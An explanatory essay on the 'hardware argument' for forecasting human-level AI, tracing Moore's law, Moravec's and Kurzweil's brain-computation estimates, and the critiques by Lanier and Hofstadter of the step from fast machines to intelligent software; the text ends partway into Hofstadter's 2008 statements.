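# Why faster hardware does not guarantee good AI software: the critiques by Lanier, Hofstadter and Chalmers

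## What is the hardware argument for early human-level AI?

The hardware argument is a way of forecasting when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. Human-level AI means, roughly, a system at least as capable as an average person across intellectual tasks. Proponents estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then extrapolate the long fall in the price of computing to estimate when a cheap machine could perform as much. They expect human-level AI within a few decades of that date. Computer scientists and futurists have made versions of the argument since the 1980s, and most of them expected human-level AI by the middle of the twenty-first century or soon after.

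The computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2008) and the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) all criticised the argument's step from fast machines to intelligent programs. Most of the argument concerns the machines, and a century of price data supports that part, but there is much less data for the step to intelligent programs.

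### Hardware, software and Moore's law

Hardware is the physical machine, including its processors, memory and wiring. Software is the instructions that the machine carries out. The same laptop can play chess or keep accounts by running different software on the same hardware. An algorithm is the step-by-step method that a piece of software follows, which a patient person could also work through on paper.

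Two algorithms for the same job can require vastly different amounts of computation. Suppose someone wants to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. Reading from the top takes half a million comparisons on average. Checking the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating takes about twenty. Even on a computer a thousand times faster, reading from the top would take as long as five hundred comparisons on the old machine, so it would still be slower than the better method on the old machine.

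Hardware has improved on a regular schedule. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, reported that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 he slowed it to a doubling every two years. That version, now known as Moore's law, has held up well. According to Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average processor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, or one doubling every 2.03 years. Moore's law is a forecast that chip makers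 adopted as a target and organised their research to meet, not a law of nature.

Computing power per dollar is more useful for forecasting AI than transistor counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that people cite Moore's law with different doubling times and shift from talking about chip density to talking about chip speed. He preferred to restate the law as exponential growth in price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Price-performance matters because researchers have budgets, and a machine that exists in one weapons laboratory does little for a university group that cannot afford it. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months.

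### The argument, premise by premise

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reconstructed the argument in order to examine it. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford. They presented the paper at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised the argument on his blog, in substance as follows:

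1. Moore's law will make processors with the power of a human brain cheap by about 2040.
2. Cheap processors of that power will bring human-level AI within 30 years.
3. Human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence as AI systems design better AI systems.
4. Therefore an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070.

Sandberg found the premise about processors "pretty plausible" and the one about the explosion moderately plausible. In favour of an explosion, he mentioned that people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. Critics usually dispute the second premise, the step from cheap brain-level processors to human-level AI, and he named Lanier, Hofstadter and Chalmers as examples.

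Shulman and Sandberg give different numbers in the abstract of the conference paper. They expect processing power beyond the brain's to become inexpensive within several decades and the software for human-level AI to follow, probably within two decades, so that human-level AI probably exists before 2060. Their conclusion there does not mention the explosion. Both versions are compatible with a hardware date of 2040, since 2060 less twenty years is 2040. They differ on whether the software takes twenty years or thirty, and Shulman and Sandberg derive neither number in the abstract or the blog post. The blog version also leaves no time for the explosion itself, because 2040 plus 30 is already 2070.

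The forecast therefore takes the date when brain-level hardware becomes cheap and adds the number of years people will then need to produce the software. A trend line gives the hardware date, but the number of years for software is a guess unless somebody can explain why it should arrive on schedule.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The best-known figures for when hardware will match the human brain come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he measured computing power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. To estimate how much computing power a given amount of nerve tissue is equivalent to, he used the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already reproduced its job.

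The retina is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections, ten times a second, at 100 instructions each, come to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

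Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale by volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only a thousand, so scaling by the number of neurons would have given a figure a hundred times lower. But 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron in the brain, which Moravec conceded is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons.

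The estimate that 100 million MIPS would match the brain assumes that somebody already knows how to write efficient enough programs, so it depends on software as well as hardware. Bostrom recognized that in 1998 nobody understood the neocortex, the outer layer that does most of the brain's high-level work, well enough to compress it into such programs. He noted that if people had to build a whole artificial brain first to learn the shortcuts, they would come too late to help with the first human-level AI.

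Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the near-even match as support for his estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and one thirtieth is just the value that makes the two numbers agree.

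In 1998 the most powerful experimental supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the 100 million MIPS target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars each. Moravec did not expect anyone to use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less, so he asked when the machine's "brain" would cost about $1,000. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought from 1900 to 1997. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every eighteen months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every twelve. An individual AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or until about 2016 at one doubling a year and about 2024 at one every eighteen months. Moravec predicted cheap machines of this power in the 2020s and expected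 it in home computers before 2030.

Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error about the brain's processing power has a limited effect on the forecast. Bostrom also calculated that simulating every neuron individually would take 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. With doubling times of twelve to eighteen months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, so the thousandfold difference moves the date by eleven to sixteen years. The effect of an error about software can't be limited in this way, because nobody has a similar growth curve for estimating how far away the right program is.

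### Why Moravec expected the software to follow

Among the early forecasters, Moravec gave the most substantial defence of the second premise, that intelligent programs would arrive along with the machines. He started from AI's embarrassing record. By the late 1990s, some forty years of research had, by his reckoning, barely matched the mental power of insects, and many AI veterans concluded that human-level machines were centuries away.

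Moravec answered that for thirty of those years AI researchers' machines had not become more powerful. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centres used the largest computers of the day. Then disappointment set in, military funding shrank after the Vietnam war, and the number of research groups grew, so each group bought cheaper and cheaper equipment. A 1 MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, a 1 MIPS workstation cost $10,000 later in the decade, and a 1 MIPS personal computer cost $1,000 by 1990. After that, researchers stopped moving to cheaper machines and benefited from every improvement in price-performance, so they had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

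In Moravec's account, faster computers enabled programs to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec saw the same pattern in computer vision, where harder tasks seemed to need faster computers: 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 to follow a complicated grey patch and 100 to follow a road.

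He used chess as a comparison. Because beating a champion was good publicity, computer companies kept lending their best machines to chess programmers during the decades when hardware in other AI fields was not improving. Chess programs improved steadily, from beginner level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997, while the other fields stagnated, as one would expect if hardware had been limiting progress. Bostrom used the same history to argue that AI's past failure was no evidence against its future success, since the cause of the failure was about to disappear.

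The history is good evidence that weak hardware held AI back, but chess is a doubtful guide to whether hardware was the only obstacle. Chess has fixed rules and an obvious method, searching through possible moves, so machines could use any extra speed to search further. Moravec credited the improvement in chess machines to a handful of good ideas and "especially" to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. It is much less clear that anyone in 1998 had a program that could hold a conversation but ran too slowly.

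He had a partial answer to this as well. He observed that hand-crafted programs worked best on small machines, but programs that learned from examples did better on machines of around 100 MIPS. Early software for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and later versions learned unusual typefaces from samples. If that pattern continued, programmers would have to supply less and less of the knowledge, and more hardware would directly yield better software.

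### Kurzweil, Solomonoff and Vinge

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, brought the argument to a wide public. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that a machine would need 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, to do the job of every region of the brain without copying it cell by cell. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he calculated that simulating the behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19. He predicted a $1,000 machine capable of 10^16 calculations a second for 2020 in a set of questions and answers about the book, and for about 2023 in the appendix. He expected both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He predicted the "Singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, for 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would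 be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil did not think hardware would be enough. In his talk *The Singularity*, he granted that without the right software one has "just" an "extremely fast calculator". In his later book, he wrote more plainly that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", a line quoted in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI. He expected the software to come from neuroscience. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data, and that there would be effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. His argument thus relied on exponential trends in both neuroscience and the price of computing. AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil shows the understanding of the brain growing fast in some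 sense but never measures it in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the software will be ready by the time the hardware is.

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning from data, is a less typical proponent of the hardware argument than his place on Shulman and Sandberg's list suggests. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost about ten million dollars and that the price halved every four years, reaching about $300,000 by 2005. But his date for human-level AI depended on the arrival of a general theory of problem solving rather than on that price. He called the theory "the most critical bottleneck" and expected it to take anything from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Once the theory existed, he allowed five to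 ten years for machines that improve themselves and read English, and a few more for a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields for which people had designed it. Nearly all the uncertainty in his forecast comes from how long the theory would take. The falling price matters mainly later, when researchers can afford ten thousand copies of the machine.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied more openly on the hardware trend. "Based largely on this trend", Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported disagreement about the brain's computing power. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons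 compute far more than generally believed and that computers might fall short by ten orders of magnitude. Closing a gap that large would take fifty years even if computing power doubled every eighteen months.

Vinge expected writing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". He inferred that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But if the software is tricky, hardware parity with the brain marks only the earliest plausible moment for AI, and his upper limit of 2030 needs a justification other than the hardware trend.

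### Necessary, sufficient or predictive

These forecasts mix three claims about hardware that need quite different evidence.

One claim in the hardware argument is that people will not build human-level AI on machines much weaker than a brain. Moravec's account of the frozen decades supports this claim, and Vinge accepted it, apart from what he called a "far-fetched possibility" that someone might run a human-equivalent mind very slowly on a weaker machine. Better algorithms could also lower the hardware requirement. Even if the claim is true, it sets only an earliest date and is compatible with human-level AI arriving in 2030, in 2300 or never.

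A much stronger claim is that human-level AI requires nothing beyond powerful enough hardware. None of these forecasters believed it. Kurzweil denied it outright, and Solomonoff and Vinge both expected a hard search for the right methods. There was already evidence against the literal version of the claim by October 2005, when Bostrom noted in a postscript to his paper that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

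The hardware argument assumes that hardware predicts when human-level AI will arrive. This is a stronger claim than that hardware is necessary, but a weaker one than that it is sufficient. It holds if the other ingredients follow the hardware after a fairly regular delay. A farmer can likewise forecast the harvest from the date of sowing because rain and sun usually come, but the forecast fails in a drought. The second premise makes this kind of claim, with a delay of twenty or thirty years, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why the other ingredients will arrive in that time.

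Sandberg summarized the critics' case in one sentence that contains two objections. One is that people can have amazing hardware without knowing how to run an AI on it. A processor carries out whatever instructions it receives, and doubling its speed does not improve those instructions. This refutes the claim that hardware alone is sufficient, however fast it is. It is a weak objection to the actual forecasts, though, because their proponents agree with it and have allowed time for people to work out the instructions.

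The other objection is that good hardware will not obviously lead to good software, which makes it harder to predict when AI will arrive. Cheap computing may speed up the search for the right programs, or the search may depend on rare insights that come no sooner on a faster machine. This is an empirical question, so the objection could turn out to be wrong. Sandberg listed several ways hardware helps: it makes larger datasets usable, lets programs evolve new algorithms, and feeds an industry that draws more clever people into computer science. He and Shulman nevertheless judged the link between hardware and AI performance "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many domains. If they were right, a forecast of twenty years is no better founded than one of eighty. A delay between the hardware and the software would also affect how abruptly AI arrives, which was the subject of their talk.

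Both objections are compatible with the claim that hardware is necessary. A critic can accept that AI needs as much computing power as a brain, and that this much will be cheap by 2040, and still decline to name a year for human-level AI. Such a critic needs a reason to expect software to lag, and Lanier, Hofstadter and Chalmers gave different reasons.

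## Why did Lanier think software would not keep pace with hardware?

Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality" and founded VPL, an early company in that field, expected software to lag because he had tried to improve it himself. The journalist Damien Cave reports in *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2001 profile, that Lanier spent much of his twenties looking for a way to write programs that would not break over small faults. "I ultimately didn't pull it off," Lanier admitted.

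In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the science website Edge, Lanier (2000) attacked six beliefs that he found common among his colleagues and called "cybernetic totalism". The first four concern philosophy and biology, and include the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information. The fifth is that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity, and the sixth is that computers will soon overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. Lanier made most of his case about software in response to the fifth belief, which is a more general form of the second premise, the step from cheap brain-level computing to human-level AI. He named Kurzweil and Moravec among his opponents and suspected that they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones.

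### Who writes the first program?

An intelligence explosion needs a first program that can design a better one, and somebody has to write it. Lanier objected that humans had "given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". Forecasters therefore have to explain where the program will come from, although the lack of evidence does not show that humans will never write it. Lanier thought that his opponents expected computers to become smart on their own and then write it.

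The usual proposal was to copy Darwinian evolution. A programmer varies a program at random, keeps the variants that perform best, and repeats. By 2000 researchers had worked on such methods for over a decade. Lanier enjoyed taking part in this research and found some of the isolated results impressive, but he thought none of it had improved software in general. He also argued that evolution is brilliant at optimising but poor at strategy. It produced feet, claws and fins, for example, but never a wheel. A process that keeps only small improvements gets stuck once no small change helps, even if a very different design would work far better.

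In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to the manifesto, Kurzweil (2001) largely agreed with Lanier. He did not expect human-level intelligence to come from simply running a huge evolutionary program, and he accepted that such a program would get stuck. He disputed only Lanier's example of the wheel, since wheel-like structures exist among proteins and evolution did produce a species that builds wheels. The two men disagreed about whether programmers had a better source of ideas for building intelligence, and Kurzweil proposed the human brain.

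### Bloat, brittleness and old code

Lanier called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people did not write much better software as computers got much faster. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors speed up and memory gets cheaper, until they use up the new machine's capacity. He conceded that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and language translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases and networks. But he thought the core techniques for writing software had not kept up.

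Lanier thought software would not keep pace mainly because it is brittle. He wrote that it "breaks before it bends". A small flaw in a steel beam usually reduces the weight it can carry only slightly, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all, or may run for years and then fail on a particular date. Each part has to fit the others exactly, so a part is hard to change once others depend on it. Programmers therefore keep old code and build around it.

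Old code then makes software harder to expand. Lanier pointed to the endless subtle incompatibilities between pieces of software that people had written for different purposes. If any two pieces can conflict, 10 pieces have 45 possible conflicts and 100 pieces have 4,950, so a program ten times as large has about a hundred times as many. Planning ahead would help, but it takes time and money, and most of the benefit goes to later programmers. Under Moore's law, each faster processor also gives companies a reason to rush out another version.

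Anders Sandberg listed Lanier among the critics of the second premise in 2010, but he had objected to Lanier's argument ten years earlier. In *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, a message to a mailing list, Sandberg (2000) complained that the same argument would apply to all of engineering. Engineers also use imperfect tools and make mistakes, and they correct for them with failsafes, redundancy and quality checks. Sandberg joked that by Lanier's reasoning every design should end up as an inoperable pile of redundancy. Kurzweil gave examples from software itself, saying that programs were landing a growing share of aircraft and monitoring patients in critical care with very few breakdowns.

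These examples refute the claim that complex software must be fragile. But Lanier had allowed that people could approximate reliable complex software at great expense. Engineers can also state in advance what a correct landing is and test the program against that description. Nobody had a comparable description of general intelligence in 2000, so the methods that made landing software safe were of limited use for writing intelligent programs.

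Edge also published replies from its Reality Club, a discussion group of scientists and writers. One came from the historian of technology George Dyson, and *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000) quotes most of it. Dyson recalled a 1956 paper in which the mathematician John von Neumann explained how to build reliable machines from unreliable components. Dyson thought it made no difference whether good code ran on bad hardware or bad code on good hardware. He welcomed bad code because it was pushing computing towards the fault-tolerant methods of molecular biology, where molecules find each other by matching a pattern instead of looking up an exact address.

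Dyson's equivalence is doubtful. Redundancy works well for hardware when the parts fail independently. If three circuits each give a wrong answer one time in ten, and the machine takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three copies of one faulty program make the same mistake on the same input, so a vote among them doesn't correct it. Dyson's remark about pattern matching is more promising, because a program that accepts approximate matches can tolerate errors that would stop an ordinary one.

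Other members mostly addressed Lanier's philosophy. Two of their replies, from Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, don't help to decide whether software will keep up with hardware. Cave reports that Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, urged Lanier to stop thinking of people as fundamentally different from machines. Dennett considered whether Lanier thought his opponents' dream was impossible or feared that they might achieve it. He took Lanier to mean that they are wrong about what they will build but may still build something evil.

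Lanier returned to brittleness in 2006, contrasting software with biology, where he thought small changes in genetic information cause small changes in the body. Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, attacked the comparison in *Reply to Lanier* (2006), part of an exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He pointed out that changing a single letter in one of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. He added that DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes, which can fail in either case. If he is right, brittleness does not by itself prevent a system from becoming intelligent, because brains grow from brittle instructions too.

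### What a machine a thousand times faster can do

Lanier's most precise argument is about how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Faster processors come with larger memories and disks, so people process more data. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time needed to solve it, and he thought surprisingly few essential algorithms did better.

How much a program gains from faster hardware depends on how its running time grows with the number of items, n. Reading a list takes time proportional to n, and comparing every item with every other takes time proportional to n^2. Trying every possible combination of items takes time proportional to 2^n, so each additional item doubles the work. At Lanier's rate of one doubling every year and a half, computers become about 1,000 times faster in fifteen years. The table compares what the three methods gain from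 that speedup.

| Running time grows as | What the faster machine can handle in the same time | Running time if the data also grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as many items | Unchanged |
| n^2 | About 32 times as many items | 1,000 times as long |
| 2^n | About 10 more items | Starting from 50 items, longer by a factor of more than 15,000 digits |

On a machine a thousand times faster, a job that takes n^2 steps can handle about 32 times as much data in the same time, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. A job that tries every combination of items can handle only about 10 more items, because each extra item doubles the number of combinations and a thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings. If the old machine could manage 50 items, the new one can manage 60. If the data also grow a thousandfold, the n^2 job needs a million times as many steps, so an hour's work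 takes about six weeks even on the faster machine.

For such methods, only a better algorithm can help much. This supports Lanier's general point, but his own example fits it poorly. In about 1990, a program on his laptop indexed the contents of all his files in about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was far faster, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

Indexing takes little computation by these standards. The program reads each file once and sorts the words, and good methods sort n words in time proportional to n multiplied by the logarithm of n. Sorting a billion words therefore takes 1,500 times as long as sorting a million. If the machine is also 1,000 times faster, a job that once took an hour should take an hour and a half, still much less than a whole night.

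Lanier's other, better explanation was that different parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Suppose the new disk held 400 times as much and its connection was 50 times as fast. Reading the whole disk would take eight times as long, so a one-hour job would take all night, and a faster processor would not shorten it. But with these figures the new laptop could have indexed the old disk's contents in a little over a minute. Lanier was waiting longer because he had far more to index, so the story is weak evidence that software had become worse.

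Kurzweil made a similar reply to Lanier's complaint that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress. He argued that users kept demanding more functions, and that faster processors would quickly have removed the delay if users had been content with the old ones. He invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a fifteen-year-old computer.

This argument is also difficult to apply to AI. Lanier wrote that the computation many problems require rises more steeply than Moore's law. But Moore's law describes growth over time, while the computation an algorithm requires grows with the size of the problem. Comparing the two requires knowing how much larger the problem gets each year. The amount of data on a personal disk or the web keeps growing, but matching one human brain is a problem of fixed size.

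Kurzweil pointed out that the brain thinks in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. A computationally feasible method must therefore exist, even if most known algorithms become too slow on large problems. But that does not mean anyone will find it within a particular number of years, which a forecaster would also have to show.

### Lanier's verdict

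Lanier wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outrun all these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". This conclusion is moderate because it allows that such achievements may come, even soon. Like Solomonoff's forecast, it makes the date of AI depend more on new ideas than on the price of processors.

Lanier went further elsewhere in the manifesto, predicting that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if software progressed over the next half century as it had over the last. Like his opponents, he was extrapolating a trend, but he had less data. Kurzweil and Moravec could plot the price of computing over a century, whereas Lanier had examples of disappointing programs and no measure of how fast software was improving. He imagined "a planet of helpdesks" where, after another twenty or thirty years of better hardware and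 mediocre software, almost everyone would be maintaining computers.

### The neural network that has an insight

Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of its nature. He considered this "the single most important question related to the future of mankind" if the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec were at all credible. He had only what he called metaphorical support for the idea that the difficulty is intrinsic. If one thinks of species as programs, nature has a software crisis too, because evolution is still very slow even though it has improved its own methods, for instance by introducing sex.

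Lanier proposed that both evolution and software build up layers that change at different speeds. An operating system, for example, changes more slowly than the applications that run on it. The slow layers protect the fast ones but usually determine what the whole system can do.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to get around the slow layers with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the many numbers that determine its behaviour. The network could run even on an old operating system. Moore's law would make it huge and fast, until one day it had "a moment of insight" and rewrote the operating system. Lanier rejected this because in every example he knew, "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs quickly evolve resistance to antibiotics but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can quickly write a new applet, a small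 program that runs inside a web page, but it will closely resemble other applets.

This passage is the closest the manifesto comes to the route AI research later took, but its argument is thin. Lanier drew a general rule from two examples and wrote only that the trade-off "might be" inherent. His suggestion that nature and nurture form slow and fast layers in the human mind also counts against his argument. A child's genes barely change while the child learns a language, and the same child could have learned any other language, or gone on to learn law or topology. The fast layer can therefore change enormously while the slow one stays the same. Similarly, training can give a neural network very different skills without any change to the code that runs it.

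Lanier had better grounds for doubting that size and speed would be enough. A larger network still needs data to learn from and a method for adjusting its parameters. People had to supply both, and Moore's law did not predict when they would know how.

### Kurzweil's trends and Kurzweil's plan

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) distinguished quantity from quality more sharply than he had in the manifesto. He agreed that computers were getting bigger and faster, but argued that it did not directly follow that computer science was also improving exponentially.

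Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points that fitted the curves he wanted. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the Mars missions that had recently failed, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Real trends also stop. Dinosaurs grew larger for a time, but not indefinitely. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from working for a living. Technology and productivity did keep improving, but people still had to work, perhaps because of unequal wealth, population growth, and laws and habits that favoured work.

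Kurzweil answered that adding more data points made his trends clearer. He granted that a particular technology levels off, but said people then move to another, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors when they could no longer shrink the tubes. He thought the dinosaurs were a poor comparison because cheaper computing, unlike a larger body, is always an advantage. He attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people who struggle with today's difficulties to underestimate long-run progress. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could transcribe all of it in fifteen years.

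Most of this concerns hardware, where Lanier did not deny the exponential trend. Kurzweil had two pieces of evidence about software. One was speech recognition, which Lanier had already conceded. In 1985 a $5,000 package recognised 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a $50 package recognised 100,000 words in continuous speech after five minutes of training. The words recognised per dollar had risen 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every 14 months. But some of that gain came from faster computers, and a company can charge less per copy when it has more buyers. The figures show that software products improved greatly, but not how much better programmers became at writing them.

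Kurzweil's other evidence is more directly relevant and partly supports Lanier. He had written software for forty years, and his teams of three or four people now did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates would make programmers about 32 times as productive and improve the price-performance of processors about a billion times. So by Kurzweil's own estimates, software was improving exponentially but falling further behind hardware.

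Kurzweil objected that Lanier had ignored his plan to get the software from neuroscience rather than from ordinary progress in programming. The plan was to work out how each of the brain's several hundred regions processes information and write programs that do the same. To show that this was feasible, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used those models as a first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise.

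Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years. In 2001 he predicted cheap brain-level hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030, close to the dates in his later book. Programmers' productivity would only about triple in the decade between, so the 2030 date depended almost entirely on neuroscience. Modeling a dozen of the several hundred regions is a real start, but it is weak evidence of how hard the others will be, especially those involved in reasoning rather than hearing.

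Kurzweil gave a better answer to the worry about brittleness by pointing to his own field, pattern recognition. Methods used there, such as neural networks, organise themselves in response to data and can behave in complex ways without the brittleness of hand-written logical rules. The brain seemed to organise itself too. Kurzweil estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much. Most of the detail must therefore come from partly random growth and from experience.

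If this is right, nobody has to write a mind line by line, and the part people do have to write may be quite short. But a short program can still be very hard to find. There are 2^184,000,000 possible programs of 23 million bytes, and evolution took billions of years to produce the one in the genome.

### Hand-written and learned software

Lanier's complaints about brittleness, accumulated code and hurried programmers mainly concern hand-written software. He complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", but programs that learn from examples are statistical and often give a reasonable answer to an input that is slightly wrong or unfamiliar. According to the writer Andrew Smith, George Dyson later argued that early programmers adopted rigid methods to compensate for unreliable machines. Once hardware could run trillions of cycles without a mishap, programmers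 could use looser, probabilistic software, including machine learning. Better hardware therefore did allow a different kind of software, which Lanier had not considered. But learned programs still run on hand-written operating systems, where the older problems remain.

The arguments about running time also apply to learned software. When a standard language model relates the words of a text to one another, the work grows with the square of the text's length. Processors training a neural network can also sit idle while they wait for data, as Lanier's laptop waited for its disk. Both problems limit how much people gain from faster chips, but they do not make progress impossible.

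Machine learning changes Lanier's question about who writes the first program more than it changes his other points. People write a program that learns, and training supplies much of what a programmer would otherwise have to work out. Lanier was right that somebody still had to invent a learning method good enough for the job. But his evidence was that people were bad at writing large, intricate programs, which is little reason to doubt that they could invent a short one that learns.

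### Lanier's later views

In *Kicking Off the Conversation* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Lanier was less certain how badly old code would hold software back. He discussed Lifestreams, the computer scientist David Gelernter's system for organising a person's documents without traditional files. He wrote that the time such ideas took to come into use would show how bad the problem of old code was, and he hoped he had been too pessimistic. He was still critical of existing programs, and his column *Jaron's World* in *Discover* magazine (Lanier, 2007) appeared under the line "Most software stinks".

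By 2014 Lanier was criticising the way people talked about dangerous AI. The blog post *Views from The Edge* quotes him on experts who warn that machines will become smart, take over and destroy humanity. He called this a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going", and objected in particular to its talk of an end of human agency. He had made the same objection in the manifesto, arguing that people who treat technology as autonomous give up their own responsibility for it. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need in order to look good to simple credit-scoring programs. He thought they were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart.

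## Why did Hofstadter doubt that faster machines would bring minds, and what changed his view?

Douglas Hofstadter based his doubts on his view of the human mind, rather than on experience with software as Lanier did. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1980 for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about how a mind can arise from mindless parts. He and his doctoral students also wrote programs that imitated small pieces of human thinking, such as noticing an analogy.

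Hofstadter spent years debating the forecasters in person. He once explained that he did so because Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that readers could hardly separate them. Chalmers (2010) mentions that Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000, and lists his 2005 essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" among the few academic discussions of the subject. Callison-Burch's Slashdot post, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, announced the 2000 symposium, which brought Kurzweil and Moravec to Stanford. Hofstadter returned there in May 2006 to speak at the Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil was the lead speaker. An attendee's account, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), describes Hofstadter as one of the less hostile sceptics. The attendee thought his best point was that the subject needed much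 more rigorous discussion.

### Hofstadter's statements of 2008

Sandberg's 2010 list of critics, *Why early singularities are softer*, cites "Hofstadter, 2008" without giving a title. Two statements from June 2008 fit that date, and it is unclear which he meant.

The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked ten scientists and technologists about the singularity. In a short reply, Hofstadter said it might happen someday, but he doubted it would happen "in the next couple of centuries" because he thought life and intelligence were "far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe".

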